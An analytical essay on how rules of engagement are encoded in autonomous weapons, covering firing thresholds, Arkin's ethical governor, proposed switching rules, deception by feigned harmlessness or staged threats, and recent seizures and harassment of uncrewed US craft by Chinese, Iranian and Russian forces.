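# Deceiving Autonomous Weapons: Feigned Harmlessness and Hostile Acts Without Gunfire

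## How rules of engagement become machine rules, and how they can be exploited

An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The 2023 US directive uses nearly the same definition and, as *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* notes, counts a weapon as autonomous even when an operator watches it and can override it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that sensors pick up heat, shape, movement, speed or a radar signal, and the system compares the readings with a "target profile" (a generalised description of a kind of target) and strikes if they match. The person who activated the weapon does not choose the particular target and will probably not know when or where the strike will fall.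 This does not require artificial intelligence. Land mines work this way. Some loitering munitions (drones that circle an area until they find something to hit) and the rapid-firing guns that ships carry against incoming missiles also do so in some modes.

Most such weapons today attack missiles, radars and warships, usually where civilians are absent and under a supervisor who can call off the attack. The ICRC sees armed forces moving toward using them against more kinds of target and in more kinds of place. That shift makes deception easier, because most people, trucks and fishing boats are harmless, so a hostile one can pass for harmless in a way that an incoming missile hardly can. The ICRC lists deceptive countermeasures, along with hacking and spoofing (feeding a system false signals), among the reasons autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime.

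Rules of engagement are a force's orders on when, where and against whom its units may use force. They must stay within the laws of war, as Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) points out. They can also be stricter than the law for political, diplomatic or operational reasons, according to the Canadian Armed Forces' *LOAC Handbook* (2025) on the law of armed conflict. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement* describes how US commanders at as many as nine levels adapt a standing baseline to their own theatre and mission, and the soldier at the bottom carries a pocket card.

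The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference work for US military lawyers, advises those who write rules-of-engagement cards for soldiers to use short sentences, put one idea in each and avoid qualified language. Rules in that form look almost ready to program, but the handbook also warns that the card is no substitute for training. It describes exercises in which role players approach a checkpoint peacefully, grow agitated and eventually start shooting, so that soldiers practise recognising the change. A machine would have the card's rules and whatever its designers managed to substitute for that training.

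### Status and conduct

The American baseline is the Standing Rules of Engagement, an instruction that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in June 2005. *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) still calls it the backbone reference for US forces. Much of it is secret, and the latest public text is a redacted copy that the Department of Defense (2023) released after a freedom-of-information request. Under these rules, a unit may engage someone because of their status or their conduct.

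Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, US units may attack its members without waiting for them to do anything. The *Operational Law Handbook* describes this as a shift in the basis for engagement "from conduct to status". The Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) quotes a training example in which soldiers may shoot an unarmed enemy soldier who only stares at them, because he belongs to a hostile force. But members who are surrendering, or who are too wounded or sick to fight, have protected status, meaning legal immunity from attack, as civilians and medical units do.

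Against anyone else, a unit may use force in self-defence only in response to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property it has designated. It also includes force used directly to impede a unit's mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent use of force, including the threat of force to impede the mission.

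Neither definition requires gunfire. The instruction's examples of obstruction are interference with the recovery of US personnel and of vital government property. Under its maritime section, foreign forces commit a hostile act if they use force to disrupt the American salvage of certain government property at sea, and US forces are to counter it with proportionate measures. Ramming or seizing a navy's uncrewed boat would seem to fit the same definition, since both use force and stop the boat's mission.

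Intent is harder to establish than an act because it is a prediction. Under the instruction, "imminent" need not mean immediate, and the judgement depends on all the facts known at the time. Obvious signs of intent include aiming a weapon or pointing a fire-control radar, the kind that guides a shot. The instruction also lists indicators for ships, aircraft and space systems, but these are blacked out in the released copy, presumably because an opponent who had them would know which behaviour to avoid and which to imitate.

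The sentence introducing the lists survived, and it warns that no list of actions will define hostile intent in all cases. Commanders are to use their best judgement, taking intelligence and the political situation into account. The appendix on space operations adds that its chart is not a "checklist". For aircraft, the instruction tells commanders to consider whether the crew might be lost, in distress, defecting or overpowered by hijackers. Any of these could produce the same radar track as an attack.

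A weapon that attacks based on a target's status has to recognise features such as a tank's outline or a radar's emissions, while one that attacks based on conduct has to interpret behaviour. US doctrine deliberately does not reduce that interpretation to a list, but software needs either a list or a statistical model that has learned a substitute for one. Such a model may well weigh more cues than a rules-of-engagement card could hold. But its designers still have to choose the score at which the weapon fires, and its training examples may come largely from people who had no reason to deceive it.

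### The forms that rules take in a machine

A target list is the simplest form of machine rule, and it corresponds to engagement on status. The designers store profiles of radars, vehicles or ships, and the weapon attacks whatever matches. The ICRC considers this most defensible for objects that are military by nature, because their legal classification will probably not change between activation and strike. A pickup truck or a house becomes a lawful target only through how someone uses it, which a profile captures badly. An opponent can defeat a list by disguising real targets or by building decoys that match a profile.

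Most lists come with a confidence threshold. A classifier gives an object a score, such as 0.93 for "tank", rather than a definite identification, and the rule sets the lowest score at which the weapon may act.

Geographic limits confine the weapon to an area, often for a fixed period. Human commanders have had similar limits. According to Breaking Defense (2026), commanders of US military installations could previously engage a drone only inside the installation's "fence line". New guidance removes that limit without specifying how far beyond the fence line commanders may now act. It also treats unauthorised surveillance of a designated facility as a threat. Under the old rule, someone who knew about the limit could film a base with a drone from just outside the fence line, and the commander had no authority to bring the drone down.

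Protected categories work as exclusions. The machine holds fire if it detects a medical emblem, raised hands or the coordinates of a hospital, however high the target score. Because an exclusion overrides everything else, an enemy has the most to gain from faking the signs that trigger it.

Another possible rule, "fire only if fired upon", is much stricter than the US standing rules, which let a unit respond to an imminent threat and to force that does not involve gunfire. A designer might still choose it because shots are easier to detect than intentions, and waiting for the first one does not endanger a crew if none is aboard. But the machine would not respond to any hostile act short of a shot.

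Whatever their form, these rules are largely fixed when the weapon is activated. The ICRC argues that the commander must assess at that point whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and period of its use. An enemy can repeat a trick that might make a human sentry suspicious the second time, and a weapon with fixed rules will respond the same way each time until someone changes them. Letting the weapon learn during the mission could address this, but the ICRC regards weapons that change in this way as probably indiscriminate by nature, because their users cannot foresee what they will strike.

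### The threshold for firing

A weapon can err in two directions. In a false positive, the machine treats something harmless, empty or friendly as a threat and responds. In a false negative, it treats a real threat as harmless and holds fire. Let W be the cost of a wrongful strike, H the cost of wrongly holding fire, and p the probability that the person or object in view is hostile. Firing is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)W. Holding fire has an expected cost of pH. Firing is the cheaper choice when (1 − p)W < pH, which rearranges to:

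p > W / (W + H)

The derivation assumes that correct decisions cost nothing and that the machine has no third option. Only the ratio of the two costs matters.

Suppose a force considers a wrongful strike nine times as bad as a missed threat. With W = 9 and H = 1, the threshold is 0.9. The machine guards a road on which half the people it meets are hostile. Of the harmless, 80% show a sign of surrender, such as raised hands, when they see the machine. Of the hostile, 5% do. Out of 200 people, then, 80 harmless and 5 hostile ones give the sign, and someone who gives it is hostile with probability 5/85, or about 0.06. The machine holds fire and is nearly always right to. (People who give no sign are hostile with probability 0.83, which is also below the threshold, so the machine would need further evidence, such as a visible weapon, before it fired on them.)

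If the opponent learns the rule and 60% of the hostile people raise their hands, the probability that a person with raised hands is hostile rises to 60/140, or 0.43. That is still far below 0.9, so the machine holds fire, and 60 hostile people get past it instead of 5. Feigning would never make the machine shoot at this threshold, because the probability would reach only 0.56 even if every hostile person on the road raised their hands.

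A force that is losing people this way will want to change something, and H is the easiest thing to change. If it raises H to 20, the threshold drops to 9/29, or 0.31. Since 0.43 is now above the threshold, the machine fires on everyone who signals, including the 80 of the 140 who mean it. This is correct by the force's own accounting, because shooting all 140 carries a penalty of 80 × 9 = 720, while sparing them carries one of 60 × 20 = 1,200.

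This result requires both changes. With H at 20 and only 5% of hostile people feigning, people who raise their hands would still be safe. The sign stops protecting anyone once more than 36% of hostile people use it falsely.

One objection is that the law does not treat surrender as something to be weighed against other factors. The exception in the *Operational Law Handbook* makes no allowance for times when feigning has become common. A force can respect that by coding surrender as an exclusion outside the formula instead of a weighted term inside it. This design is better, but most of the difficulty remains because the machine must still determine whether raised hands amount to surrender, and that determination has its own threshold.

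Armed forces also do not treat W as infinite. The 2023 US directive, as quoted in *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, says that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and does not mean never engaging. Someone has to decide what is acceptable. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained in March 2026 about "stupid rules of engagement", he was in effect arguing about the ratio of W to H.

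The other way to respond to feigning is to keep the threshold the same and improve the evidence. Soldiers at checkpoints already do this. The *Operational Law Handbook* describes how signs, loudspeakers, barriers, lasers and warning shots slow an approaching car, and how the driver's reaction gives soldiers clues about intent. In the formula, that reaction raises or lowers p before anyone has to fire. The method works as long as hostile drivers find it difficult or disadvantageous to react as harmless ones do. The handbook notes that it is much harder to use on patrols and in convoys, where soldiers cannot arrange the ground to suit it.

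In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) draws a similar standard from the philosopher Robert Nozick. On Nozick's account, identifying someone as a civilian counts as knowledge only if the observer would not have done so had the person been a fighter. Raised hands come close to meeting that condition when 5% of hostile people use them, but plainly fail it when 60% do.

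### Three kinds of exploitation

Feigned harmlessness is the deception in the worked example, and it aims to produce a false negative. Devitt lists ways a fighter might conceal his status, such as going without a uniform, travelling with a child, hiding weapons and spoofing intelligence networks. An adversary can also insert the false sign directly into the data, without staging anything in front of a camera. In one of her scenarios, a tank crew is about to fire on a building that is a lawful target, but an adversary has taken over the crew's data feed and inserted civilians walking past. Real civilians happen to be there too, so the crew would be right to hold fire, but only by luck, because the feed would have shown civilians in any case.

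The natural countermeasure is to require agreement between independent sources. Devitt imagines an armed drone that normally confirms a target through its own image classifier, a human operator and outside intelligence. She suggests that if the drone loses communications and has only its own camera, it may have to abandon the mission. This is a sensible protection against wrongful strikes, but it also means that an opponent can make the drone turn back by jamming its communications.

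Jamming of that sort belongs to a different kind of exploitation, hostile acts without gunfire that fall below the machine's trigger. Ramming, seizing, blocking and mock attacks also belong here. The opponent needs no disguise, because the machine holds fire even if its sensors register exactly what is happening, as its rules do not count the behaviour as an attack. Better sensors therefore do not help. For US forces, the law is not the obstacle either, since the trigger written into the machine is narrower than the standing definition of a hostile act, which already includes force that impedes a mission.

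Counting more kinds of behaviour as threats closes the gap, and the new American drone guidance does this by treating surveillance as a threat. But a broader rule also catches more innocent behaviour, because a hobbyist's camera drone near a base may look much like a spy's.

It also gives an opponent more ways to stage a threat. The opponent tries to cause a false positive by presenting the machine with something its rules treat as an attack, without attacking, so that it fires at a decoy, at bystanders or at its own side. The machine may waste ammunition or reveal its position, and the opponent may also gain politically. According to the *Operational Law Handbook*, one purpose of rules of engagement is to keep US actions from forcing a potential opponent into a "self-defense" response. A staged threat is meant to force that response from the machine. American planners take this risk seriously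 in their own deceptions. Under the standing rules, a tactical deception plan goes to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for review if the other side could interpret it as hostile intent.

As a general safeguard against a mistaken response, the standing rules call for warning the other party and giving it a chance to withdraw when time and circumstances permit. Time and circumstances usually do not permit this against a fast missile, so the defensive systems with the least time to check are also the least able to use this safeguard.

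An adversarial input is a pattern or signal designed to make a machine-learning model misread what it senses. It can make a threat look harmless or something harmless look like a threat. A force cannot protect itself against both by adjusting only the machine's threshold for treating something as a threat. Lowering the threshold to catch people who feign harmlessness makes it easier to trigger the machine with a staged threat, and raising it does the reverse.

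The law of war distinguishes perfidy from ruses. Perfidy is inviting an enemy to trust that one has protected status while intending to betray that trust, and it is unlawful when the deceiver uses it to kill, injure or capture. For example, a fighter commits perfidy if he raises his hands to get close enough to shoot a soldier. A ruse is a lawful deception, such as camouflage, false radio traffic or a decoy like a dummy tank that draws a drone's fire. Lawyers disagree about whether deceiving only a machine can be perfidy.

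## Restraint written as code: Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, spent the late 2000s working out how to program the laws of war and a mission's rules of engagement into an armed robot. The US Army Research Office funded the work with a three-year, $300,000 grant, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. His final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), describes the aim as an artificial "conscience" that limits what the robot may do. Its main component is the ethical governor, software that checks every lethal action before the robot carries it out.

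The ethical governor is named after the mechanical governor that keeps a steam engine running within safe bounds. In Arkin's design, the robot's ordinary control system picks a target and proposes an attack. The governor sits between that system and the weapons, and it can block the attack or change how the robot carries it out, but it never proposes one.

### How the governor decides

The governor applies two kinds of rule. A prohibition forbids lethal force in some circumstance, such as near a hospital, and an obligation requires it, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Prohibitions that come from the laws of war sit in a long-term memory, which nobody can change without a special two-key permission. Rules for the current mission sit in a short-term memory. The check then runs as follows:

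1. The sensors assign the target a class, such as "combatant", and a degree of certainty. If the certainty is below a threshold that the force set before the mission, the robot holds fire. It may move to get a better look.
2. The software turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into plain statements, such as "target is within the kill zone" or "target is near a medical facility".
3. It compares these statements with the prohibitions. If even one applies, the governor blocks the attack and reports which one it was. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor reclassifies it as a non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.
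4. It then checks the obligations. If none applies, the robot does not fire, even though the attack would be lawful.
5. If at least one applies, the governor searches through the available weapons and release points for the combination that does the least collateral damage. If the least damaging option is still too harmful for a target of that importance, the robot holds fire.

Write λ for the certainty, τ for the threshold, F₁ to Fₙ for the prohibitions and O₁ to Oₘ for the obligations. Before the search for a weapon begins, the following must be true:

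λ ≥ τ, and not (F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₙ), and (O₁ or O₂ or … or Oₘ)

An opponent can make the robot hold fire by making just one prohibition apply, whatever else the sensors detect. Making it fire wrongly is harder because every part of the condition must be met, but a convincing decoy convoy on open ground inside the kill zone would pass every step.

Arkin's group built a prototype and tested it in a robot simulator, using a simulated uncrewed aircraft with made-up weapon data. The aircraft's control system tried to attack every enemy it recognised, so any restraint had to come from the governor. In one scenario, enemy troops had gathered in a cemetery for a funeral. The governor treated the cemetery as a cultural landmark, found that a prohibition applied and blocked the attack.

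In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. A mission rule required attacks on convoys, so the governor searched for a way to attack that would spare both buildings. It found a release point for a 500-pound bomb, although people in the taxi might die. In both scenarios, the aircraft identified everything on the ground correctly, and no opponent tried to deceive it.

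The cemetery scenario closely resembles a real decision. In July 2006 a US drone photographed a group of Taliban in southern Afghanistan, 190 of them by NBC's count. CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban* reports that the US military considered a strike. After watching for some time, it concluded that the group was in a cemetery and was probably burying fighters who had died earlier that day. The military did not strike and gave no reason. NBC said the rules of engagement barred attacks on cemeteries, but defence officials would not promise to avoid such sites in every case because militants often sheltered in them.

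Arkin's coded rule is cruder than that. It applies whenever a recognised target is close to a cultural landmark, so it would block the attack whether the troops were burying someone or setting up mortars. An opponent who knew the rule could avoid attack without staging a funeral, simply by staying near landmarks on the machine's map. The machine would hold fire even though it had identified him correctly. The officers in 2006 decided against a strike only "at that specific location and time", so they could still reconsider.

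### The argument from self-sacrifice

Arkin is convinced that robots can behave better than soldiers in battle, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly. His first reason, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, is that a robot does not need to protect itself when it cannot clearly identify what it detects. A frightened soldier may shoot at someone he cannot identify because waiting could get him killed, but a robot can wait because a commander can accept losing it.

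To show the room for improvement, Arkin cites a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office of soldiers and Marines who had served in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating non-combatants, meaning that they had needlessly damaged property or hit or kicked someone. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to do so. These are serious failings, but the figures do not measure how often soldiers shoot harmless people out of fear, which is the mistake that self-sacrifice would prevent.

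The earlier threshold for firing, p > W / (W + H), illustrates the argument. Here p is the probability that the other person is hostile, W is the harm from a wrongful strike, and H is the harm from wrongly holding fire, which includes the loss of whoever holds fire. Suppose W is 9, a soldier's own life counts for 9, and the rest of what he is protecting counts for 1. His H is 10, so firing does less expected harm once p passes 9/19, or about 0.47. If a robot takes his place and its loss counts for nothing, H drops to 1 and the threshold rises to 0.9.

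Most of this gain disappears when the robot is guarding other people. If an attacker who got through would reach a barracks, and we count that loss as 20, the soldier's threshold is 9/38, or 0.24, and the robot's is 9/29, or 0.31. So the argument is strongest for a robot patrolling alone and rather weak for one guarding an occupied barracks.

Waiting also gives someone who is feigning harmlessness more time to get close. Arkin's design partly addresses this because the robot can use the time to collect evidence, and can go where it would be reckless to send a soldier. A man hiding a rifle under his coat then has to keep it hidden at close range. But a closer look does not help against the man in the cemetery, because the robot has already identified him as an enemy.

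### The 2014 switching rules

Arkin's governor can only veto an attack that another part of the robot has proposed. Musandu (2014), an independent researcher, objected that this makes it a bottleneck that might block many legitimate attacks. His paper, *Humanitarian Algorithms*, proposes a protocol that also decides when to start an attack. Each time the weapon senses a target, it generates a "codified key", which records details such as the target's position, behaviour, markings and presumed allegiance. The key then activates one of 14 switching rules.

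Under the attack-aggressor rule, a weapon that detects hostile action attacks whoever started it "or their supporting structures". The weapon has to recognise an action as hostile, trace it to its source and work out what supports that source. Someone who fired from beside another group's position could draw an attack onto that group. If a flash or a bang alone counts as hostile action, he might not need to fire. The weapon would not respond to a hostile act that its designers left out, such as ramming.

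The target-surrendered rule spares a target that complies with a demand to surrender, and has the weapon keep tracking it. This is better than a rule that looks only for raised hands, because the machine makes a demand and observes the response. But the person has to understand the demand and the machine has to recognise compliance, which is difficult even when everyone is sincere. A fighter can also fake surrender by complying for as long as it suits him. Tracking should reveal whether he picks up his weapon again, but it ties up sensors, and several people pretending to surrender in different places might occupy the machine while others moved. Arkin's governor calls for friendly forces to take the prisoner, but the problem remains until they arrive.

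Another rule disarms the robot if non-combatants or other non-hostile people capture it, and a separate rule makes it self-destruct if hostile forces do. The robot must therefore identify its captors, which may be the hardest judgement of the three. Fighters in civilian clothes would get an intact robot with its weapons disabled. The opposite mistake could be worse, because if the robot misidentified villagers as fighters, it might destroy itself while they stood beside it. A designer could avoid this judgement by having the robot disable its weapons and erase its software no matter who captures it.

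Musandu warns that designers must anticipate "induced attacks", in which deception, tampering or interference makes the weapon fire when it should not. One safeguard is the "key clash". If a key activates more than one rule, the command module cancels all the resulting actions and waits for another key. Another rule calls off an attack under way when new readings contradict the old ones. In his example, a missile is flying towards what seems to be a man planting a roadside bomb when new readings show a toddler playing marbles.

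Both safeguards work by preventing the weapon from attacking, so they could help against a staged threat but not against an enemy feigning harmlessness. An opponent who could produce contradictory signs at will might also keep the weapon waiting indefinitely. The rules conflict when a robot can no longer move, because one requires it to disarm and another requires it to destroy itself. On a literal reading, it would do neither. A test might have exposed this conflict, but the paper proposes a protocol without source code and reports no trials.

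### Funeral processions and soldiers on their knees

Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey, computer scientists who want a ban on autonomous weapons, have given two hypothetical examples of how fighters might exploit protective rules. If a weapon spared funeral processions, troops could disguise themselves as one. If it spared children, soldiers could walk on their knees to pass as children. The Sharkeys argue more broadly that a weapon can cope only with deceptions its programmers anticipated, and that the number of possible deceptions is infinite.

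This is partly right. Nobody can write down every trick in advance, but a machine does not always need a rule for each one. If it recognised children by height alone, a kneeling soldier might well fool it. If it also measured body proportions and gait, it would probably detect him, even if none of its designers had thought of kneeling. The funeral is harder, because soldiers posing as mourners can look exactly like real mourners and differ only in their purpose.

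The Sharkeys acknowledge that human soldiers could fall for either disguise, but they argue that people understand social situations and sometimes sense that something is wrong. A soldier might notice, for example, that the mourners are walking in step. Arkin trusts human judgement less. He points out that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already believe, which he cites as a likely factor in the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He argues that robots need not share this weakness and can combine information from more sources before firing. Both sides have good examples, but these don't show how often human intuition prevents deaths or causes them.

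Human and machine guards differ more clearly in how their errors repeat. Suppose a disguise has a 30% chance of fooling any one guard, and a group of fighters must get past ten. If the guards are people who judge independently, the fighters' chance of getting past all ten is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If the guards are machines with the same fixed rule, the disguise fools all of them or none, so the chance is 30%. The average number of guards fooled is three in both cases.

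Repeated attempts make this worse. If an opponent tries ten unrelated disguises on one machine, each with a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. He can then use that disguise against the whole fleet, whereas a disguise that has fooled one human guard still has only a 30% chance of fooling the next. The real gap between machines and guards is smaller than these figures suggest, because soldiers share training and prejudices, and identical machines see a scene from different angles and in different light. But the machines would have to vary a lot to close that gap.

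Testing disguises on a working weapon is dangerous because a failed disguise may draw fire. An enemy who captures the weapon can test them without that risk. Musandu argues that the only way to find out whether an autonomous weapon complies with the law is to capture it, take it apart, decompile its software and run tests on it. An enemy who did this would also learn which disguises work.

A force can keep only some of the rules secret. It can hide its certainty thresholds, map of protected sites and mission orders, and change them between missions. But the prohibitions in the governor's long-term memory come from published law, so an opponent can guess most of them without capturing anything. Arkin also deliberately made them hard to change, and the opponent knows that a law-abiding force cannot delete them when he abuses them.

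Uniformity does make repairs faster, because a force can update the software on every machine at once but would have to retrain soldiers unit by unit. Someone has to notice the trick first, though. The governor's reports would help, because they record which prohibition blocked each attack, and a sudden run of blocked attacks near cemeteries would be worth investigating. The kneeling soldiers would leave no such record, because the control system would never have recognised them as enemies and so would never have proposed an attack for the governor to block.

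Musandu considers the governor's inability to learn for itself a defect. He would let a weapon use what it learns without supervision to restrain or examine a proposed attack, but not to start one. This is a sensible limit on wrongful strikes, but it also means that an opponent could teach the weapon to ignore a procession by sending harmless ones past it for a month.

Arkin's standard is the human soldier, so refuting him would require showing that a robot is fooled more often than a soldier, or with worse results. The public may expect more of robots. In the survey Arkin ran for the Army project, 66% of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for a robot than for a soldier. The typical respondent was a young man who already had a positive attitude to robots.

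The more serious difficulty is that Arkin's group assumed robots would eventually be able to distinguish legitimate targets from others accurately, and built the governor to act on that information. Arkin lists better recognition of combatants and non-combatants among the "daunting problems" still to be solved. Feigned harmlessness is meant to make this recognition fail. The governor can then apply its rules without error and still spare the wrong people, because it can check an identification only against the sensor data and intelligence it receives.

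### Explicit rules in current weapons

The Army project met its goals, according to Arkin, but it delivered only an architecture and a simulation. Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department intended to use the system. In a 2017 interview with Robohub, a robotics news site, Arkin described an "intervening" ethical governor that his group had since developed for health care. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) had already extended the case for enforcing moral standards in robots to eldercare and robot nannies.

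Weapons in service follow explicit rules, but mostly the simpler ones that the ICRC describes, such as a target profile and limits on area and time. When a learned classifier identifies the target, such rules can still determine where and when the weapon may act on the result. No publicly known weapon in service checks each attack against coded legal prohibitions and mission obligations the way Arkin's governor does, although armed forces keep much of their targeting software secret.

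## Uncrewed craft rammed, seized and harassed without a shot

Between 2016 and 2023, Chinese, Iranian and Russian forces seized or damaged American uncrewed craft in at least five incidents without firing a gun or a missile. None was an autonomous weapon, since those at sea were unarmed and crews on the ground flew the aircraft remotely. The incidents therefore show an opponent's methods rather than a failure of machine rules, but they are still useful test cases for the rules a force might give an armed craft.

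### Seizures at sea

On 15 December 2016 the USNS Bowditch, a US Navy survey ship with a civilian crew, was recovering two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles north-west of Subic Bay in the Philippines. The gliders collected data such as water temperature and salinity. Cronk's *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea* reports that a Chinese submarine rescue ship launched a small boat and picked one up. The incident took place within 500 yards. The Bowditch radioed to ask for the glider back. The Chinese ship acknowledged the messages, ignored the request and sailed off, according to US officials quoted in KBIA's *China Says It Will Return Seized U.S. Underwater Drone In 'Appropriate' Way* (2016).

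China's Defence Ministry said its ship had found "unidentified equipment" and checked it for navigation safety before discovering it was an American drone, Fortune (2016) reported. US officials answered that the glider was clearly marked and that the Chinese ship had been following the Bowditch. China returned the glider on 19 December. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on Return of U.S. Navy* (2016) called it a "sovereign immune vessel", a status that bars other states from seizing it. Lawfare's *Water Wars* noted that the Pentagon was still trying to find out whether the sailors at the scene or officials in Beijing had decided to seize it.

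At about 11 p.m. on 29 August 2022, the US Fifth Fleet saw a support ship of Iran's Revolutionary Guards towing a Saildrone Explorer in the Persian Gulf. The Explorer is an uncrewed boat about 23 feet long that carries cameras and radar. The patrol ship USS Thunderbolt and a helicopter responded, and about four hours later the Iranians released the tow line and left, according to U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's *U.S. Navy Foils Iranian Attempt to Capture Unmanned Vessel in Arabian Gulf* (2022).

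On 1 September the Jamaran, a frigate of Iran's regular navy, hauled two more Saildrones out of the Red Sea. Two nearby American destroyers each launched a helicopter and stayed on the scene, talking to the frigate, until it released the boats 18 hours after taking them. The US Navy said in *U.S. Navy Statement on Iranian Incident in Red Sea* (2022) that the Saildrones had been at least four nautical miles from the nearest shipping lane. Iranian state television said they were on the shipping route and that the frigate had warned a US destroyer twice before seizing them "to prevent possible accidents", as quoted in AFP's *Iran briefly seizes two US Navy drone vessels in Red Sea* (2022). The boats came back without their cameras. A US official could not say whether the Iranians had removed them or they had fallen off, according to the U.S. Institute of Peace.

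Both governments presented the seizures as a service to shipping. That excuse is easier to make about an uncrewed craft, because an empty boat can look like a hazard and nobody is aboard to object. Iran's navy called the Saildrones "abandoned", according to the International Crisis Group. Days later, however, Iran's chief of staff said that its ships would do the same again to foreign uncrewed craft in their path. In 2024 a Chinese state broadcaster's channel posted a video that it said showed the coastguard retrieving a submarine-detecting device that a US aircraft had dropped near the disputed Second Thomas Shoal, Yuanyue Dang reported in the South China Morning Post.

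### Harassment in the air

On 14 March 2023 two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an MQ-9 Reaper, a large remotely piloted drone, over the Black Sea. They dumped fuel on it and flew in front of it several times. One then struck its propeller, forcing the operators to bring it down in the sea, according to U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023). Caleb Davis reported for Reuters that Russia's defence ministry said the fighters had neither touched the drone nor used their weapons, and blamed the crash on "sharp maneuvering".

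Two days later the Americans published video from the drone's camera. U.S. European Command's *Camera footage release from U.S. Air Force MQ-9 interaction with Russian SU-27* (2023) describes two passes in which a fighter released fuel, and says the fighter hit the drone on the second. The camera feed was then lost for about 60 seconds, and when it returned it showed a damaged propeller.

Russia also objected to the flight itself. Its ambassador in Washington said the drone had its transponders off and had entered an airspace zone that Russia had declared for the war in Ukraine. Just Security's *The Russian Intercept of the U.S. Reaper and International Law* places the drone in international airspace, about 75 miles south-west of Crimea, and describes it as unarmed. Motoring.co.za reported that a Pentagon spokesman declined to say whether it carried weapons.

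On 23 July 2023 a Russian fighter flew a few metres above another MQ-9, over Syria, and dropped flares, which aircraft normally use to draw off heat-seeking missiles. One flare severely damaged the propeller, according to U.S. Air Forces Central's *Russian unprofessional behavior over Syria* (2023), but the remote crew flew the drone home. C4ISRNET's *Russian jet damaged US drone with flares over Syria, US military says* reports that a senior American commander called it an attempt to knock the drone out of the sky. The US Air Force released its footage after a Russian official seemed to blame American forces, according to Breaking Defense.

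Most of the recent incidents over Syria involved drones, SpaceWar reported, but Russian pilots harassed crewed aircraft too. A week earlier, one had flown close to an American surveillance plane with four people aboard.

### Three rules for an armed craft

If each of these craft had been armed and had decided for itself when to fire, three possible rules would have produced very different results.

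| Incident | Return fire only | Respond to any hostile act | Respond to hostile intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glider, South China Sea | China takes it | Fires on the boat's crew as they pick it up | May fire as the boat approaches |
| Saildrones, Persian Gulf and Red Sea | Iran takes them | Fire on sailors who attach a tow line or haul them aboard | May fire on any ship that comes close |
| MQ-9, Black Sea | Russia brings it down | Fires after the collision, or earlier if dumping fuel counts | May fire before the collision |
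| MQ-9, Syria | Suffers the damage, unless it mistakes a flare for a shot | Fires once flares fall on it | May fire as the fighter moves overhead |

Anyone can seize an uncrewed craft that only returns fire, as long as they don't shoot at it. Dropping flares near it could still draw fire, because a sensor that watches for something hot leaving an aircraft might record a flare as a missile launch. The craft would then shoot at a crewed fighter that had not fired a weapon.

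Responding to any hostile act would protect the craft better, and the American definition of a hostile act includes force that impedes a unit's mission. But the craft would have to recognise such an act. The glider had finished its pre-programmed survey and was returning to its ship, so it was debatable how much of its mission remained. Its sensors might not have been able to distinguish a Chinese crew lifting it from the water from the Bowditch's own crew doing the same. If it had identified the Chinese crew correctly and fired, it would have killed sailors over equipment that China returned four days later. The Saildrones would have killed sailors over boats that the Navy recovered within a day.

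Over the Black Sea, a rule permitting fire in response to a hostile act would probably have applied too late. If dumping fuel on the drone does not count as force, the first clear hostile act was the collision that wrecked its propeller, and shooting then would not have saved it.

Only the rule on hostile intent could have saved the drone, because it lets a craft fire before being hit. It would also be the rule most likely to start a fight, since fighters often intercept foreign military aircraft and then leave. In the view of Michael Schmitt, the law professor who wrote the Just Security analysis, the Russians seem to have meant to discourage the flight rather than down the drone. Someone programming the rule would have to find a cue that separates a pass that will end in a collision from all the others, and the pilot himself may not have known which his would be.

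Encounters between crewed vessels show how much aggression human crews tolerate. The U.S. Institute of Peace lists four incidents in 2021 and 2022 in which Revolutionary Guards vessels came within 50 to 150 yards of American ships. The American crews responded to one with about three hours of warnings and manoeuvres, two with warning shots and one with a warning flare. A machine that treated a fast approach to within 150 yards as a sign of hostile intent might well have fired on the fast boats in three of those incidents.

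The threshold for firing from earlier, p > W / (W + H), needs an extra term here. It treated a correct shot as free. In peacetime, killing a pilot or a boat's crew carries a heavy cost even if they really were trying to take the craft, because people die and the other side may retaliate. Call that cost E. Firing now has an expected cost of (1 − p)W + pE, while holding fire still costs pH, so firing is cheaper only when:

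p > W / (W + H − E)

If E is at least as large as H, no probability is high enough to justify firing. Suppose losing the craft counts as a harm of 1, killing the people taking it as 5, and a wrongful strike as 9. Even if the machine were certain they were stealing it, firing would do more harm than holding fire, so more accurate sensors would not change the decision. If the same attack also threatened a crewed ship, and H rose to 20, the threshold would be 9/24, or about 0.38.

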